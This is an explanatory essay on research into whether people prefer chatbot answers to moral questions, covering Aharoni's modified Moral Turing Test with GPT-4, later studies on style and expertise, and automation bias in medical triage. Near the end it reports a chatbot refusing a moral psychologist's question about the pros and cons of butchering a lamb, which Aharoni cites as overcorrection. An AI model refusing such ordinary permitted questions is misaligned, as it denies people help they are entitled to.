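Lawyers' use of chatbots drew Aharoni's attention from legal decisions to AI, but he also wanted to know more broadly whether people would trust chatbots' answers to moral questions. He told Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, that if any capacity was still uniquely human, it had to be moral reasoning. He compared the new chatbots to a psychopathic personality, because they seem rational and articulate but lack the emotional checks that make people moral agents. Yet people were already asking them whether to tip a waiter in Italy and which car to buy, a choice that affects the environment even if the buyer does not see it as a moral one.

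### A Turing test for moral answers

A computer passes Alan Turing's test if judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which the judges read only moral discussion. A machine that reasoned better than people would fail this test, because judges could identify it by the quality of its answers. Allen and his co-authors therefore also proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test (cMTT), in which judges say whose answers are morally better. The machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the human's.

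As far as Aharoni and colleagues knew, nobody had run either test systematically. In 2024 they published a version of both, which they called a modified Moral Turing Test (m-MTT). Participants could not question the machine, and the researchers did not tell GPT-4 to pose as a human. They wanted the test to resemble everyday use, in which a person types a question and reads one answer.

The researchers took ten scenarios from Aharoni's prison research, five moral transgressions and five conventional ones. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two raters then chose the best answers, looking for a moral reason, a conclusion they agreed with and general quality. The researchers asked GPT-4 for direct answers of at most 600 characters, because its initial attempts were much longer than the students' answers,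 and kept the first answer it then gave to each scenario. They also corrected grammar and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. The final GPT-4 answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that this was wrong because the man had hurt an innocent person and robbed someone hard-working to feed his addiction. GPT-4 answered that the man was using force and intimidation, which violated the passer-by's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the stolen money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer is more formal but also closer to the facts. Nothing in the scenario shows that the passer-by worked hard or that the man took his money. GPT-4's answer also refers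 to stolen money, but its main reason, the threat to the passer-by, applies whether or not the man took any.

The survey received 299 complete responses from a sample of American adults matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers analysed 286 of these after removing people who had failed a check on attention or comprehension. Participants first compared two answers to each scenario without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could also say they had no preference. They then learned that a computer had written some of the answers and tried to identify which ones.

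### Ratings and guesses

The researchers scored each question from -10, for someone who chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for someone who always chose the student. The median score for overall quality was -1.40, so a typical participant chose GPT-4 only one or two more times than the students across the ten pairs. The effect size (r = -0.64) is large by the usual convention, but it mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how far they leaned.

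The preference was clearest for intelligence (median -3), followed by rationality and agreement (both -2). GPT-4 was also rated higher on trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person, each with a median of -1. Differences in compassion, emotionality and bias were not significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten questions. GPT-4 passed by the cMTT's standard, though its lead was larger on intellectual qualities than on moral ones.

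Before revealing that a computer was involved, the researchers asked participants who had written the answers, and only seven suggested a machine. This is weak evidence that GPT-4's writing passes for human, because the listed options were high-school students, undergraduates and philosophy graduate students. Anyone who suspected a computer had to choose "some other source" and type it in.

Once participants knew a computer was involved, they identified it fairly well, which the researchers had not predicted. The share who chose correctly ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs and averaged 71%. It was 79% for the gunpoint robbery. The study also found that 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. Dolan misreported this as people recognising the AI in about 80% of cases, and the chapter list in Lifeboat Foundation's *Breaking the Moral Turing Test*, a page about a talk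 Aharoni gave at the Future Day 2026 event, contains the same mistake. Someone who got six of the ten pairs right counts towards the 80.1% but was right only 60% of the time.

Aharoni told Dolan that people could recognise the AI "because it was too good". The paper presents this as only one possibility. If it were the main reason, people should have identified the AI most often where they most preferred its answers. They preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones (medians of -0.90 and -0.40 on a scale from -5 to +5), yet they identified it slightly less often on the moral ones, about 70% against 73%. These figures count against his explanation, though ten scenarios are too few to settle the matter.

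From a list of possible differences, participants most often ticked word choice and length, which 70% selected. Both differences were real, but participants chose them after learning that a computer was involved, and people are often poor at explaining their own judgments, as Aharoni's work on punishment suggests.

### Better reasoning or better writing

In *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response to the study in the same journal, other researchers attribute the preference for GPT-4 to its style. The original results are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4's answers were longer and more formal, and they did best on intelligence and rationality, which readers readily infer from polished prose. Aharoni and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. They did not match the answers for length because they wanted GPT-4's ordinary way of writing,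 and they called for later studies to match style more closely. They also pointed out that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use an author's word choice to work out the meaning.

If the critics are right, the study provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 reasons better than students. But its practical warning becomes more serious, because people who mistake good writing for good judgment would also trust well-written bad advice.

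In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a stronger human standard than undergraduates. They compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, though not more nuanced. The model used more moral and positive language than Appiah, but this difference in style explained only part of its advantage. The result also depends on the comparison, since Scientific American reported on another study that found "no significant difference" between the perceived value of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's.

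Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried to change the style directly. They collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday choices from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. New participants guessed whether a person or the AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the earlier version and 71% for the later one. They agreed more with people on everyday choices, but more with the AI on the most emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five.

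The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the earlier version's answers to be short and plain, with a few typing errors. Detection fell, and on the emotional dilemmas participants no longer favoured either source. This is weaker evidence for the style explanation than it seems. The earlier version's advantage on those dilemmas had not been statistically significant, so the rewriting had little to remove. The rewriting also cut each answer to under 120 characters, which must have removed some reasons along with the style. In the original answers, length, typing errors and use of the first person affected who participants thought had written them, but had no detectable effect on agreement.

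A better test would keep the reasons fixed and change only the wording. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the model's. Researchers can also make the model write more like the person it is compared with. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* did this by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to follow.

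### What raters can judge

Kilov and colleagues also asked whether short, tidy scenarios make AI look better than it is. Nearly every detail in the gunpoint scenario bears on why the act is wrong, so its writer has already picked out what matters, which people in real life have to do for themselves.

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues compared six LLMs with lay people on scenarios from earlier research. About 590 raters judged pairs of answers on five skills, including identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them and noticing what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. Its biggest lead was in identifying relevant features, where raters would choose its answer over the lay answer about 58% of the time.

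For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and left out morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. The worst, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with the lay answers. The models held up better on other skills, and one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, beat lay people at noticing missing information. The second experiment also had new lay authors and mostly British raters instead of mostly North American ones, so the irrelevant details are a plausible cause of the decline but not an established one.

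This experiment also included professional moral philosophers, a comparison Aharoni had told Dolan he would like to make. Raters did not judge the philosophers' answers significantly better than the lay people's on any skill. Perhaps training in moral philosophy does not help with everyday dilemmas. Lay raters may also be unable to recognise expert reasoning, or may not value it. If so, the cMTT has a problem that better control of style would not solve, because it uses ordinary people's approval to measure moral quality. Passing it would show that a machine's answers appeal to people, which helps predict whom they will trust but is much weaker evidence that the advice is sound.

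All the models in these studies are out of date. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so the 2024 results are best read as a record of how people responded to one early chatbot. Garcia and colleagues also call their findings a snapshot of one generation of models.

### When people know the source

Aharoni's participants rated the answers without knowing which came from a chatbot, unlike people who choose to consult one. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. They consider this the finding most likely to hold for newer models, and explain it as favouritism towards one's own group. But participants both guessed the author and gave their opinion of the same answer, so they may have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked them. Only an experiment that randomly assigns the label people see, as Aharoni's 2007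 interviewer study did, can separate the two explanations.

Disapproval of AI may not protect people from its influence. Aharoni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which advice changed people's moral judgments to a similar degree whether they were told it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. In Aharoni's own study, participants preferred a chatbot's answers but said at the end that they were fairly unwilling to ask one for moral advice, with an average of 2.38 on a five-point scale. According to the IEAI, Aharoni said in a June 2025 talk in Munich that people tend to underestimate how much AI influences them.

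Aharoni distinguishes whether people see moral intelligence in LLMs from whether LLMs have it. The false conclusions from his study that he listed at Future Day 2026 included that LLMs are morally intelligent and that people think LLMs' moral evaluations are generally superior. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues make the same point using his prison research. GPT-4 could draw the usual distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, but so could psychopathic offenders. They extend the comparison by noting that GPT-4 rated highly on rationality and intelligence but not on emotion or compassion. The ratings do not really support this extension, because participants saw no significant difference in compassion between GPT-4's answers and the students'.

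Aharoni worries most that people will accept bad advice without checking it. He told Dolan that chatbots see the world "through a pinhole", because they draw only on what is popular on the internet, and that they can give false information with a con artist's confidence. He also thinks that companies often overcorrect, and that developers have not yet found a way to make chatbots safe without making them useless. When he told one chatbot that he was a moral psychologist and asked about the pros and cons of butchering a lamb, it refused to answer.

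The 2024 study cannot show how serious the danger of over-reliance on AI is. Participants had no decision to make and received no bad advice, and few people need help to recognize that armed robbery is wrong. Researchers would have to test over-reliance with a task on which the AI is sometimes mistaken.

### Automation bias and medical triage

In his research on medical triage, in which staff decide which patients need care most urgently, Aharoni is concerned with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In Munich he described a paradox in which "as AI performance increases, human performance will tend to decrease" because people come to rely on the machine. He thinks this is a problem even if the AI is better than professionals on average, because professionals may also let it decide cases outside its training.

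Suppose a nurse working alone assesses 80 patients in 100 correctly, and an AI assesses 90 correctly. A nurse who accepts every recommendation will also be right 90 times, so relying on the AI helps on average. But the nurse no longer catches any of the AI's ten errors, even those that would have been obvious to someone paying attention. And if the AI meets an unfamiliar kind of emergency and its accuracy drops to 60, the nurse's drops with it. The paradox can therefore occur even when overall results improve. The person's own contribution still suffers, and that contribution matters most when the AI fails or is unavailable. Aharoni's stated aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either could alone.

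He outlined two triage studies at Future Day 2026, both still unpublished. In one, people learn the task with live help from an AI and then do it without help. If they do worse than people who learned unaided, the AI has probably kept them from acquiring the skill. The other study compares people who see the AI's judgment before making their own with people who see it afterwards. Judging first should make it harder to copy the AI without thinking, but people could then cling to their first answer and ignore good advice. The study will therefore be most informative if it counts how often people reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

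Aharoni wants the results to inform the design of AI tools. In 2024 he and his colleagues called for technical, legal and business safeguards, and he complained to Dolan that companies had too much freedom to regulate themselves. In Munich he emphasized design more, saying that scientists could go beyond lists of rules to "design features that actually help people". He has proposed making users justify their own judgment before they see the AI's. He has also proposed fault injection, which means deliberately inserting errors to keep users alert. In the discussion at Future Day he also considered AI as a tutor instead of an oracle.

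These features are unusually risky in triage. Writing a justification takes time that a patient may not have, and a deliberate error could harm someone if a tired nurse missed it. Both seem safer in training, where a mistake wouldn't harm a patient, but researchers would then need to show that the habit of checking lasts once the nurse is back on a busy ward.
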